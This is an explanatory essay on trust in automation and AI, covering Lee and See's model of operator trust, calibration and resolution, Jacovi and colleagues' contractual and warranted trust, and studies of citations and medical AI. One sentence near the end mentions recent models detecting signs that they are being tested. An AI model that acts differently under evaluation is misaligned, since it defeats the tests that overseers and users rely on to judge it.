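# Trust in automation and AI: from the individual operator to institutions

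## Lee and See's model of the operator who judges a machine

Research on trust in automation studies how people decide whether to depend on machines that do part of their work. The field developed around pilots, ships' officers and plant operators, who supervise automatic equipment and can usually take over from it by hand. Hardly any of them can fully understand that equipment on the job, because they must decide quickly whether to leave it on and have no time to trace how it arrives at its output. Machine-learned systems are even harder to understand. Developers fit them to data and never write out the rules they follow, so even the developers cannot tell from a system's inner workings why it gave one answer and not another.

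Most researchers in the field start from the account in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which draws on organisational, sociological, psychological and neurological studies of trust. Lee and See began with accidents in which operators failed to step in. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the potential benefit. Following Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse, or relying on automation where its critical assumptions do not hold, and the second disuse, or rejecting capabilities that the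 automation has.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of depending on the system, and trustworthiness is the system's actual capacity to do the job. For the organisations behind a machine, an audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against criteria, and certification is a public statement that it met them. Assurance is the wider work of gathering and presenting evidence that a system has the properties its makers claim.

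### From belief to behaviour

Before 2004, researchers used the word "trust" for several things. Some psychologists meant an expectation, for instance that another person will keep a promise. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, whose definition was then the most cited, meant a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Others meant the risky position that trusting puts a person in. Lee and See organized these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

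Suppose a ship's officer believes, from observation, that the autopilot holds its course well in a swell. Lee and See use "trust" for the attitude that follows, which is the officer's favourable feeling about depending on the autopilot. The officer then intends to leave it on overnight (intention) and does so (reliance). Factors other than trust can interfere with both the intention and the reliance. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but not have time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

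The operator's self-confidence is the best documented of these other influences. In experiments that Lee had run with Neville Moray, operators tended to favour whichever they trusted more, their own manual control or the automatic controller. Lee and See also describe a study of a navigation aid for drivers, in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did.

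Researchers cannot infer trust from usage alone. A person may leave a machine off because they are busy or sure of their own skill, and a person with no manual alternative may depend on a machine they distrust. The second case rarely arises in the studies behind the model, because their operators could nearly always choose manual control.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that shapes an operator's beliefs about a machine into three kinds, which they took from Lee's earlier work with Moray.

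Performance is what the automation does, including its present and past operation, its reliability, and whether it achieves what the operator wants. Process is how it does this, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it within the range they intended. As the basis for trust shifts from performance to process to purpose, the operator relies less on the automation's particular actions and more on its character.

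Lee and See reviewed fourteen earlier accounts of trust, most of them about people, and found that the qualities named in each fit under the scheme's headings. The table shows three of these accounts: Mayer and colleagues' account of trust in general, John Rempel and colleagues' account of trust in close relationships, and Shoshana Zuboff's field study of operators adapting to computerised plants.

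| Basis | What the operator knows about | Mayer and colleagues | Rempel and colleagues | Zuboff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does | Ability | Predictability | Trial and error |
| Process | How it works | Integrity | Dependability | Understanding |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it | Benevolence | Faith | Leap of faith |

People also reason from one kind of information to another. An operator who repeatedly watches a controller settle the temperature of a tank may infer something about the algorithm, and from that something about what its designers intended. Reasoning in the other direction, someone who knows what a device is for can guess how it probably works, and from that how well it will perform. Lee and See think trust suffers when these inferences do not match what the machine is seen to do, which they call poor correspondence, or do not match each other,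 which they call poor coherence. In their example, a manager does particular damage to trust when his actions contradict the intentions he professes.

Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases but can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. Lee and See add, from research on couples, that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable conduct. They use this to explain why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and fragile in others. The explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it mostly concerns trust between people.

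Researchers still use the three bases to design questionnaires and to interpret puzzling results. *A-SAW* (2026), which evaluates an AI workflow for software architecture, uses them to explain why the workflow's output scored near the top of the quality scale but did not earn high trust. This result fits Lee and See's account, because a quality score is evidence only about performance.

Machine learning weakens process more than the other bases of trust. Lee and See advised designers to simplify the automation's algorithms and show its intermediate results in a form operators can follow. But they noted that the best-performing automation sometimes needs complex algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. A designer may therefore have to choose between automation that is trustworthy and automation that is what they called "trustable", meaning that people can form an appropriate level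 of trust in it. They thought a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes be the better choice, and left the question for further research. When designers choose the complex machine, its users must rely mostly on its record and stated purpose, and cannot use an understanding of how it works to reason from one to the other.

### Three routes from information to trust

Lee and See describe analytic, analogical and affective routes by which people take in information about a machine, so having the information is not enough.

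On the analytic route, the operator weighs what is known about the machine, estimates how likely it is to succeed or fail, and trusts it accordingly. Economists and some organisational theorists describe trust this way. Lee and See accept this account as a standard for how much an operator should trust a machine, but doubt that it describes how trust usually forms, since expert decision makers seldom compare all their options.

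The analogical route takes less effort. People sort the machine, or the person, into a category and give it the trust that the category deserves. The category may come from direct experience, other people's reports, or standards, roles and procedures. For example, an operator may trust a new pump controller because an older one from the same series worked well, and a patient may trust a stranger who is wearing a white coat.

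Lee and See give most weight to the affective route. They argue that people feel trust as well as think about it, and in their diagram the arrows from feeling to analysis are heavier than those running back. Much of their evidence comes from neurology. In a gambling task, healthy people showed a physiological sign of emotion (a change in skin conductance) before a risky choice, and began to avoid such choices before they could say that these were risky. Patients with damage to a particular part of the frontal lobes could still reason but lost this warning, and chose badly. This is good evidence that emotion helps people make decisions, but it is less direct evidence about trust in machines, since nobody in those experiments was supervising one. Zuboff's field study is more direct, because it includes a boiler operator who described judging the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound,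 and feeling uneasy once computerisation had taken these cues away.

Because trust depends so much on feeling, appearances affect it too. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people that Lee and See cite, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as its response speed, a listed physical address and photographs of the organisation. More realistic images made people trust and follow a system that pointed out targets, and detailed pictures made pilots more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly. None of these features is obviously connected to how well the system works. A designer could therefore raise trust without improving the system, which is presumably why Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

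### The loop between trust and reliance

Lee and See describe a closed loop in which an operator's trust in a machine affects whether they use it, and using it gives them experience that changes their trust. Several odd findings follow from this loop.

An operator who distrusts a machine will not switch it on, so they see little of what it can do and have no reason to trust it more. The strength of this effect depends on the kind of automation. If a device highlights possible targets on a screen, operators can compare its suggestions with the raw picture even when they ignore them. If it controls a pump, they can watch it work only by letting it control the pump. This may be why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiments after the automation became reliable again. The feedback between trust and use can also magnify small differences. Two people may start with almost the same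 trust, but one has barely enough to use the machine and the other has slightly too little. The first person's trust then grows through use, while the second's declines.

Operators monitor a machine less when they trust it highly, so they miss occasional faults and their trust keeps growing. Lee and See report experiments in which people whose only task was to watch the automation caught nearly all its failures, while people who had other work to do at the same time missed many. The experimenters suspected that participants' inexperience or an unrealistic number of faults might explain this, but the result was the same with highly experienced pilots and rare faults. In a simulated flight, participants were substantially better at noticing failures after the monitoring task was handed back to them for ten minutes.

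Trust also has inertia. Lee and Moray found that a first-order differential equation could describe how it changed over time. In its simplest form, such an equation reads

$$\tau \frac{dT}{dt} = T^* - T$$

where $T$ is the operator's current trust, $T^*$ is the level that the machine's present behaviour would support, and $\tau$ is a time constant. Trust moves towards $T^*$ quickly at first and then more slowly, and after a time $\tau$ about 37% of the original gap is left. An operator with a large $\tau$ is slow to lose trust in a failing machine and slow to regain it in a repaired one. Lee and See report that the time-series model built on this idea accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. That is a close fit, although the data came from a microworld, a simplified simulation of a real plant.

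The equation in this form wrongly assumes that people respond equally to a machine's successes and failures. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment in which 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Lee and See had already concluded that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to set the level of trust, and that the predictability of a fault matters as much as its size. A small fault with erratic effects harmed trust more than a large but constant error, which operators could learn to allow for. For the same reason, they declined to name a level of reliability below which people give up on a machine. The estimates they found ranged from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the setting.

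The loop fits newer AI systems less well in one respect, because the machine in these experiments does not learn about its operator. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) objects that an AI system with a memory of earlier conversations changes its behaviour in response to its user, so research on trust in automation captures only part of the interaction between people and chatbots. The objection seems right, and it also affects calibration, because the behaviour to which users should match their trust is changing.

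### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the machine can do. They measure this match in several ways, which are easy to confuse without numbers.

In an invented example, a ship's collision-warning system judges 0.9 of encounters correctly in clear weather and 0.6 in fog. The officer's trust in it, on the same scale, stays at 0.8 in both.

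Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. In clear weather the officer's trust is 0.1 too low, which Lee and See call distrust. In fog it is 0.2 too high, which is overtrust, the dangerous error. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The system's capability falls by 0.3 between clear weather and fog, but the officer's trust does not change, so it has no resolution in this case.

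Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust is tied to particular functions, times and contexts. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in the system's capability over time and between contexts. The officer's is low because the officer's trust does not change with fog. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts each function of a system separately. Suppose the system also plans routes equally well in any weather. An officer who stops using the route planner after a bad night of false warnings has low functional specificity.

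The measures can come apart. A second officer whose trust is 0.7 in clear weather and 0.4 in fog has perfect resolution and poor calibration, since this officer's trust falls by exactly as much as the capability does but is always 0.2 too low. Averages are treacherous too. If the ship spends two-thirds of its time in clear weather, the system's average capability is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

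which is exactly the first officer's level of trust. Anyone who compared the two averages would find perfect calibration in somebody who is wrong in every hour of the voyage.

Real people do fairly well on functional specificity. In two experiments with a simulated plant, distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems, according to the abstract of Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Training and plain warnings help with context. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots who knew that a predictor of aircraft movements was not fully reliable divided their attention sensibly between it and the raw data. A trusting disposition does not seem to be the problem either. In one experiment, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a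 scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7%.

Some uses of AI leave little room for this kind of adjustment. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), which still uses Lee and See's definition of trust, distinguishes cooperative tasks from delegative ones. A doctor using a decision aid can decide in each case how far to follow its advice, but a passenger in a self-driving car has to decide whether to trust the whole system, and after that has little opportunity to act on finer degrees of trust.

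Calibration is hard to measure. The diagram in Lee and See's paper plots trust against capability and marks good calibration as the diagonal, which only works if both are measured in the same units. Experimenters usually ask people to rate their trust, often by marking a point on a line, and a mark four-fifths of the way along doesn't necessarily mean that the person expects a success rate of 0.8. It is therefore much harder to show that the level of trust is right than to show that trust rises and falls with capability, which is fairly easy. An officer's trust might also match the system's capability by luck, or because of a persuasive brochure, so later theorists call trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness caused it.

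### Faith before experience

If trust grew only out of experience, every operator would have to begin with the machine's performance, and Muir expected something similar. Rempel and colleagues' work on couples suggested that people first find each other predictable, then dependable, and only later have faith in each other. Muir proposed that trust in machines grows in the same order, and she and Moray tested the idea in experiments on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the simulation, describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). The operator has to get as much milk as possible through the plant at the right temperature. Milk that is too cool goes round again, and milk that is too hot is wasted. The operator can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and fills in a questionnaire about the pump after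 each session.

The order was reversed, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See argue that the operators' trust began with the automation's purpose because they had read a description of what it was for but had seen hardly any of the pump's performance. From this, Lee and See conclude that performance, process and purpose are kinds of information rather than stages that trust passes through, and that trust starts from whichever kind is available first.

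The finding has held up less well than the conclusion. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students in Japan. Three let the simulated plant crash, and among the nine left to analyse, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every point. After their first use of the automatic pump, ratings of dependability accounted for 90% of the variance in overall trust, against 45% for faith and 42% for predictability. A later experiment with engineering students also found that dependability was the best predictor, although faith was the best among those who said they had understood how all the parts of the plant worked.

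Neither result is strong evidence for a law of how trust develops. Nine people are very few, and at two of the four points the answers about dependability and predictability were so closely correlated that the analysis could not properly separate them. The wording of the questions is also a problem. For dependability, the questionnaire asked how far the participant could count on the pump to do its job, which is close to asking about trust itself. For faith, it asked whether the pump would cope with other states of the system in future, which a person could answer without considering the designer's purpose. Jieun Lee's students left the pump on automatic for about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% for Muir and Moray's operators. Jieun Lee suggests that people had grown used to automation in the thirty years between the studies, but admits that different plant settings might account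 for some of the discrepancy. It is still reasonable to conclude that people can trust a machine before they have much experience of it, and that a description of its purpose can help lead them to do so.

### Institutions as context

Lee and See come close to saying that trust in a description is partly trust in whoever wrote it. They ask how far research on trust between people applies to machines. A machine lacks the loyalty and goodwill that are central to trust between people, but in Lee and See's account it embodies its designers' intentions. An operator who trusts a machine because of its purpose therefore depends on designers who are not in the control room, and on someone having told the operator what those designers intended.

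Drawing on the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer, Lee and See observe that people trust engineers as a profession because of the education and regulation behind the role, not because they know what any particular engineer can do. Universities and licensing boards have already done the checking, so the person who trusts needs no information about the individual. This is the analogical route, in which trust is based on category, and it is close to what the sociologist Anthony Giddens called trust in abstract systems.

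Lee and See take from Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth a distinction between institutional trust, which depends on contracts, legal procedures and formal rules, and interpersonal trust, which depends on shared values. Rules work well in normal situations because people know what to expect of anyone who follows them. In abnormal situations those assurances no longer apply, and trust that depended on them can collapse. In one experiment, people's trust in each other declined substantially after the experimenters removed a binding contract that had governed their dealings. Sitkin and Roth add that rules can repair some kinds of damage to trust, but after someone has violated another person's basic values, more rules and legal remedies do not restore trust and can reduce it further. All of this evidence is about people and organisations, and Lee and See say only that something similar may happen with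 automation.

Alarms that often go off for nothing teach people to ignore them. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms of varying reliability. Most of the students responded about as often as they expected the alarms to be true, which is quite good calibration. Lee and See's evidence on reputation comes from a different study by James Bliss and colleagues, in which false alarms slowed people's responses, and a rumour that there were fewer false alarms than there really were counteracted the slowing, although the alarm system had not changed. The rumour affected people who had the alarms in front of them, and hearsay is likely to have more influence on people who never see the system at work.

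Trust in an institution may not carry over to a particular machine. Lee and See note that the object of trust can be anything from an institution to one mode of a single controller, and that studies of people have found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. For example, employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether it seems supportive and just. By analogy, a person might trust an aviation regulator but distrust a particular autopilot.

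Lee and See acknowledged that hardly any research had looked at how organisations or cultures affect trust in automation, and none at how such trust develops in groups that share responsibility for a machine. For such groups, they coined the term "meta trust" for one person's trust that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate. An officer who goes to sleep while a colleague watches the autopilot needs meta trust, because the officer's safety depends on whether the colleague trusts the autopilot too much. John Lee later returned to the subject with Renata in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, which models how trust in automation spreads as team members interact and questions the usual assumption that they end up agreeing. That assumption comes from studies lasting hours or days, but on a long space mission small early differences might lead to different outcomes.

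Even in a team, however, each member forms an attitude to the machine and acts on it, and the 2004 model treats everything outside the control room as an influence on that individual process. Its main diagram places organisational structure and culture, reputation and gossip around the edge of the loop, where they feed into the operator's beliefs. The measures of appropriate trust also focus on the individual operator and the machine. Calibration compares the operator's trust with what the machine can do, and Lee and See offer no comparable measure for the operator's confidence in the regulator who approved the machine or the company that described its purpose. In this model, a licence or a procedure can change what the operator believes about the machine, but the operator still decides whether to leave it running.

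## Contractual trust in AI

What calibrated trust means is fairly clear for a ship's autopilot, whose job is to hold the course. It is less clear for a model (a system that developers fit to data) that scores loan applicants, because the bank wants it to predict defaults, the applicants want it to treat them fairly, and it might do one without the other. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg (2021) ask what a person trusts a model to do, and when that trust comes from the model's real abilities.

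Under one definition of contractual trust, a person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept vulnerability to the model's actions. The contract is a statement of how the model should behave, and need not be a legal document. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can actually keep it.

A person accepts vulnerability only if they think a bad outcome is possible and want to avoid it. A loan officer who uses a credit score knows that a borrower with a high score may still default. If the officer thought the score could never be wrong, or did not mind defaults, using it would not involve trust. Distrust means believing that the model cannot keep the contract and refusing to run the risk. Someone with no opinion of the model neither trusts nor distrusts it.

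Lee and See separated the attitude of trust from the willingness to act on it, but Jacovi and colleagues' definition combines the two. As an awkward result, it excludes people who never chose to use a model. Loan applicants count as trusting a credit-scoring model only if they have a choice about using it. An applicant whose bank scores everyone does not count, because they bear the risk without having accepted it.

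The condition about risk also rules out many experiments, because asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues took seven collections of language tasks used to study explanations of AI output and sorted them by how long a person would need for each task and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. They judged only two or three suitable for studying trust, though their cut-off points were rough. One of these asks whether the report of a clinical trial shows that a treatment had an effect. Its texts average nearly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a busy reader has a reason to depend on the model. In another collection, the texts average 16 tokens, and most people can see the answer for themselves.

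### Where the idea of a contract comes from

The philosopher Katherine Hawley proposed that a person trusts a colleague to lock the office if the person believes that the colleague has a commitment to lock it and relies on the colleague to do so. Her account requires a commitment instead of the goodwill that other philosophers required, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. The commitment may be tacit, trivial, or simply part of a job. Hawley imagines two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert. Even if one is sure that the other will not shoot, this is a prediction rather than trust, because neither has made a commitment.

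In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Tallant (2017) uses "contractual trust" to mean trusting someone to do a particular thing, as opposed to trusting them in general. Tallant also found a fault in Hawley's wording. A shopper may know that an online retailer has promised delivery by Christmas and fully expect it to deliver, but still buy from a local shop to support local business. On Hawley's account this shopper distrusts the retailer, which seems wrong. Tallant therefore proposes that people can trust someone they do not rely on, if they believe they could rely on them. This agrees with Lee and See's separation of trust from use.

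Applying contractual trust to machines is controversial. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley describes the usual view among philosophers that it is "always a mistake to trust a tent, a trout, or a turkey". If a tent leaks, the camper may resent the friend who promised to mend it, but not the tent. Jacovi and colleagues answer that people attribute intentions to AI systems, so their attitude is more than reliance. This is not a very good answer, because attributing intentions to a machine does not give it a commitment. Their better point is that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, whom users may then resent for failing to meet it, as the camper may resent the friend.

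Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, keeps the idea of a contract but doesn't attribute intentions to the AI. Shen treats an AI system as a tool that always gives the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers it uses as part of the input. On this view, the contract is a specification, and any promise comes from people.

### Why the contract should be explicit

Jacovi and colleagues use an example to show that even "I trust the model to be correct" is ambiguous. In it, a model predicts which loan applicants will repay and is right half the time, no more often than a coin toss. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it has judged 500 salaried and 500 self-employed applicants, and was right about 450 of the salaried and 50 of the self-employed. A loan officer who knows this pattern can follow the model for salaried applicants and disregard it for the rest. Jacovi and colleagues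 conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its wrong ones, whatever its average accuracy. In Lee and See's terms, this knowledge gives the officer's trust "resolution".

Contracts can also cover things other than accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues suggest taking contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, whose requirements include privacy, robustness, fairness and human oversight. They compare each requirement with the documents that developers already publish, such as model cards, which describe a model's performance and intended use. These documents don't cover every requirement. For a fallback plan in case the system fails, they found neither a standard document nor a method of analysis. Some requirements are also too vague to serve as contracts. Fairness, for example, has several formal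 definitions that no model can satisfy all at once, so users can't know what to expect if a developer promises only that a model is fair.

Shen writes out what a complete contract would contain. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$C = (P, \{T_i\}, S)$$

where $P$ is the population of cases that the model will meet, each $T_i$ is something to measure about its behaviour on them, and $S$ is a rule that returns 1 if the measurements are good enough and 0 if they are not. For a tool that checks photographs of moles, $P$ might be the photographs that patients take on their own phones, $T_1$ the share of melanomas that the tool detects, and $S$ a requirement that this share be at least 95%. Its trustworthiness for a person with evidence $B$ is then the probability

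$$\Pr(S = 1 \mid B)$$

that it will succeed, given that evidence. Two people with different evidence can reasonably arrive at different probabilities for the same tool.

Hardly anyone who uses such a tool could write down $P$ or $S$. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to do it, because users otherwise assume contracts that the developer never meant to keep. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) goes further and treats the full set of a system's contracts as its "trustworthiness profile", which does for an AI system roughly what a patent does for an ordinary invention. Even an explicit contract can omit something important. The mole checker's contract does not mention skin colour, so if few of the patients have dark skin, the tool could meet the contract and still miss most melanomas on dark skin. Users would then be correct to believe that the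 tool keeps its contract, but that belief would be of little help to those with dark skin.

### Trust that the model's ability causes

A person may be right that a model will keep its contract but believe it for a bad reason. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They mean that it must be possible, at least in theory, to change the person's trust by changing the model's capability.

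Their example is a model with a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but the interface does not improve the predictions. If a user trusts the model because it looks professional, that trust is unwarranted even while the model works well, because it would stay the same if the predictions got worse. Trust based on the model's past accuracy would fall. They also cite a real case, a study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

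Trust can be poorly grounded even when the model is good. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on this account, considers a patient who follows a sound system's advice on medication merely because the system is convenient to use. This patient does as well as one who had checked the system's record, but would follow a dangerous system just as readily if it were convenient too.

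The definition suggests an experiment: measure people's trust in a model, change what the model can do, and measure their trust again. The experimenter might damage the model, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right. How much trust changes indicates how much of it is warranted. In the following invented example, nurses at three clinics use the mole checker in a simulation with old photographs and rate their trust in it from 0 to 100.

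| Clinic | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 80 | 50 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 80 | 75 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 80 | 76 |

Jacovi and colleagues do not mention a comparison group, but the test needs one. At clinic C, where the tool stayed the same, trust still fell by 4 points, perhaps because the novelty wore off. The damage to the tool therefore accounts for about 26 of the 30 points lost at clinic A, but only 1 of the 5 lost at clinic B. The nurses at A had presumably been comparing the tool's answers with the biopsy results. Those at B trusted it for some other reason, though both groups had given it the same trust ratings before the experiment.

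The test measures something closer to resolution than to calibration. If the nurses at clinic A had given ratings 20 points lower on both occasions, their ratings would have changed by the same amount. Jacovi and colleagues, however, treat "warranted" and "calibrated" as nearly the same.

In an experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed search answers to 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. Adding links to references made people trust AI-generated answers more, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid or were broken, invented or otherwise invalid. If the contract is that the cited sources exist and support the answer, the extra trust was unwarranted, because it did not depend on whether the system kept the contract.

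*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that readers trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that one citation earned as much trust as five. However, readers trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones. Readers may notice at a glance that a random citation looks out of place, but they have to click on a broken link to discover that it is broken. If that explains the result, trust is warranted only as far as people can easily check the citations.

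People often cannot check an AI's medical advice at all. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK judge 15 outputs of a system that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. Each output came with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced it. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the system was more accurate on some sets than others. The researchers compared participants' trust with the system's accuracy on the cases they had seen. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Telling people about the system's limitations, for instance that blurring or rotating a picture could change the answer, was the only kind of introduction that reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of single cases. The set of cases affected calibration much more than the introduction did, but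 it is not clear that accuracy was the reason, because the pictures also looked different from set to set.

The failure to learn is less surprising given that only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. People need feedback to adjust their trust through experience, and here they had none. Operators in a simulated pasteurisation plant can see whether the milk reaches the right temperature, but someone who gets a reassuring answer about a mole may not find out for years whether it was correct.

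### Does belief in a contract make trust appropriate?

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 articles and found many overlapping terms for trust of the right kind or amount. Sixteen of the articles referred to calibrated trust and six to warranted trust. The reviewers distinguished contractual trust from most of the other terms because it does not directly imply that the trust is appropriate. A person's belief that a system will keep its contract may have nothing to do with whether the system can.

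This criticism is true, but Jacovi and colleagues could accept it without changing their account. They already say that people can trust a model that is not trustworthy, which is why they need a separate notion of warranted trust. The criticism is fair only against someone who treats calling trust a "contract" as a sufficient explanation. Mehrotra and colleagues add that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when an attractive website leads people to trust a shop that happens to be good. Trust can also be warranted without being appropriate, as with the nurses whose trust followed the tool's accuracy but was always 20 points lower.

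One of the definitions they collected puts the contract to good use. It calls trust appropriate if the likelihood that a person gives to the system's keeping the contract equals the likelihood that it really will. In symbols,

$$\hat{p}_C = p_C$$

where $\hat{p}_C$ is the person's estimate for contract $C$ and $p_C$ the true value. This removes a difficulty with Lee and See's diagram, whose two axes have no common unit, because both quantities are now probabilities of the same event. A patient may find it hard to state such a number, of course, and somebody else has to find out the true one.

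### Reasoning and record

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two causes of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from a model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and that process must match the user's own view of how to reason about the matter. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses.

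An explanation is not enough for intrinsic trust. A small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer, is about as simple as a model can be. Suppose one predicts kidney failure from three blood measurements. Anyone can follow the questions, but a layperson, unlike a kidney specialist, does not know whether these are the right measurements or whether the thresholds make sense, and so has nothing to compare them with. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that in tasks that need expert knowledge, a layperson will not gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model.

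They slightly overstate this. One of their examples is the expectation that a model should not base its decisions on the number of commas in a text, and a layperson can hold that kind of expectation about nearly any task. A patient who learned that the kidney model used their postcode might reasonably become suspicious. But such expectations mostly help people reject a model and give them little reason to accept one.

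They also compare intrinsic trust to trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient need not understand the studies, they add, only know that they are respectable and agree with what the doctor claims. But the patient knows that the studies are respectable because of journals, universities and other doctors, so even trust based on reasoning can depend on institutions.

Since most people cannot judge the reasoning, they depend on the record. Jacovi and colleagues describe three ways of building one.

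An expert can examine the model and give an opinion, which non-experts then use in place of their own judgement. The expert need not trust the model in the sense used here, because its errors may not affect the expert. This has been compared to a teacher marking a pupil's work.

Developers can also collect data once the model is in use. This data is the most realistic available, but developers cannot choose the cases to test a particular contract, and the correct answers may be missing or arrive late.

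The remaining way to check whether a model keeps a contract is to use a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Its makers choose the cases, so they can design it to test one contract. To test a promise not to discriminate by race, for example, they can include enough people of each race to compare the results. However, a test set rarely resembles the cases the model will handle in practice.

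In each of these cases, the user learns the results of someone else's evaluation of the model. Jacovi and colleagues therefore say that extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. A good result warrants trust only if both the model and the scheme are trustworthy. The researchers call a scheme trustworthy when only models able to keep the contract can pass it.

For a contract about accuracy, the test cases have to occur in roughly the same proportions as the cases in use. Suppose that the mole checker is right about 95% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones, and that nine in ten photographs in the test set are sharp. Its score is

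$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.915$$

If only half of the photographs that patients send in are sharp, its accuracy in use is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.775$$

The model is the same and both calculations are correct. Shen describes how developers of early medical models mistakenly concluded from good results on one hospital's data that a model would do well at another hospital.

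Jacovi and colleagues add that the labels must be correct, that the world must not change much after the test, and that the measurement must represent what the contract promises. They assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is doubtful for recent models that can detect signs that they are being tested. The test set for the mole checker might fail on any of these points, and a patient who sees the 91.5% figure on a website cannot tell whether it does.

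These terms correspond only partly to Lee and See's three bases of trust, which are performance, process and purpose. Extrinsic trust is close to trust based on performance, except that Lee and See's operators mostly watched the performance themselves, while the user of a test result relies on someone else's report. Intrinsic trust is close to trust based on process, but it also requires the user to know what good reasoning looks like. The contract covers the more factual part of purpose by stating what the model is for and where it is supposed to work. Jacovi and colleagues leave out the developer's motives, in which Lee and See's operators could place faith, and count the developer's intentions only so far as they appear in what the model can do.

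### Whether anyone needs to see inside

Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Much research on explaining AI systems assumes instead that people cannot trust a model unless they can interpret it. Shen's argument depends on distinguishing four levels of access. At the first, people do not know that the model exists. At the second, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent, if at all. At the third, they can run it on any data they like but cannot see how it works. At the fourth, they can also see how it works.

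Contractual trust in a model means expecting it to behave in certain ways, and someone who can run the model on any data can observe how it behaves. Looking inside the model is therefore optional. Shen points out that doctors depend on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop. Looking inside is also not enough on its own. Programmers can check a short program by reading it, but they test a long one, and regulators want trials of a new drug even when the theory behind it is convincing.

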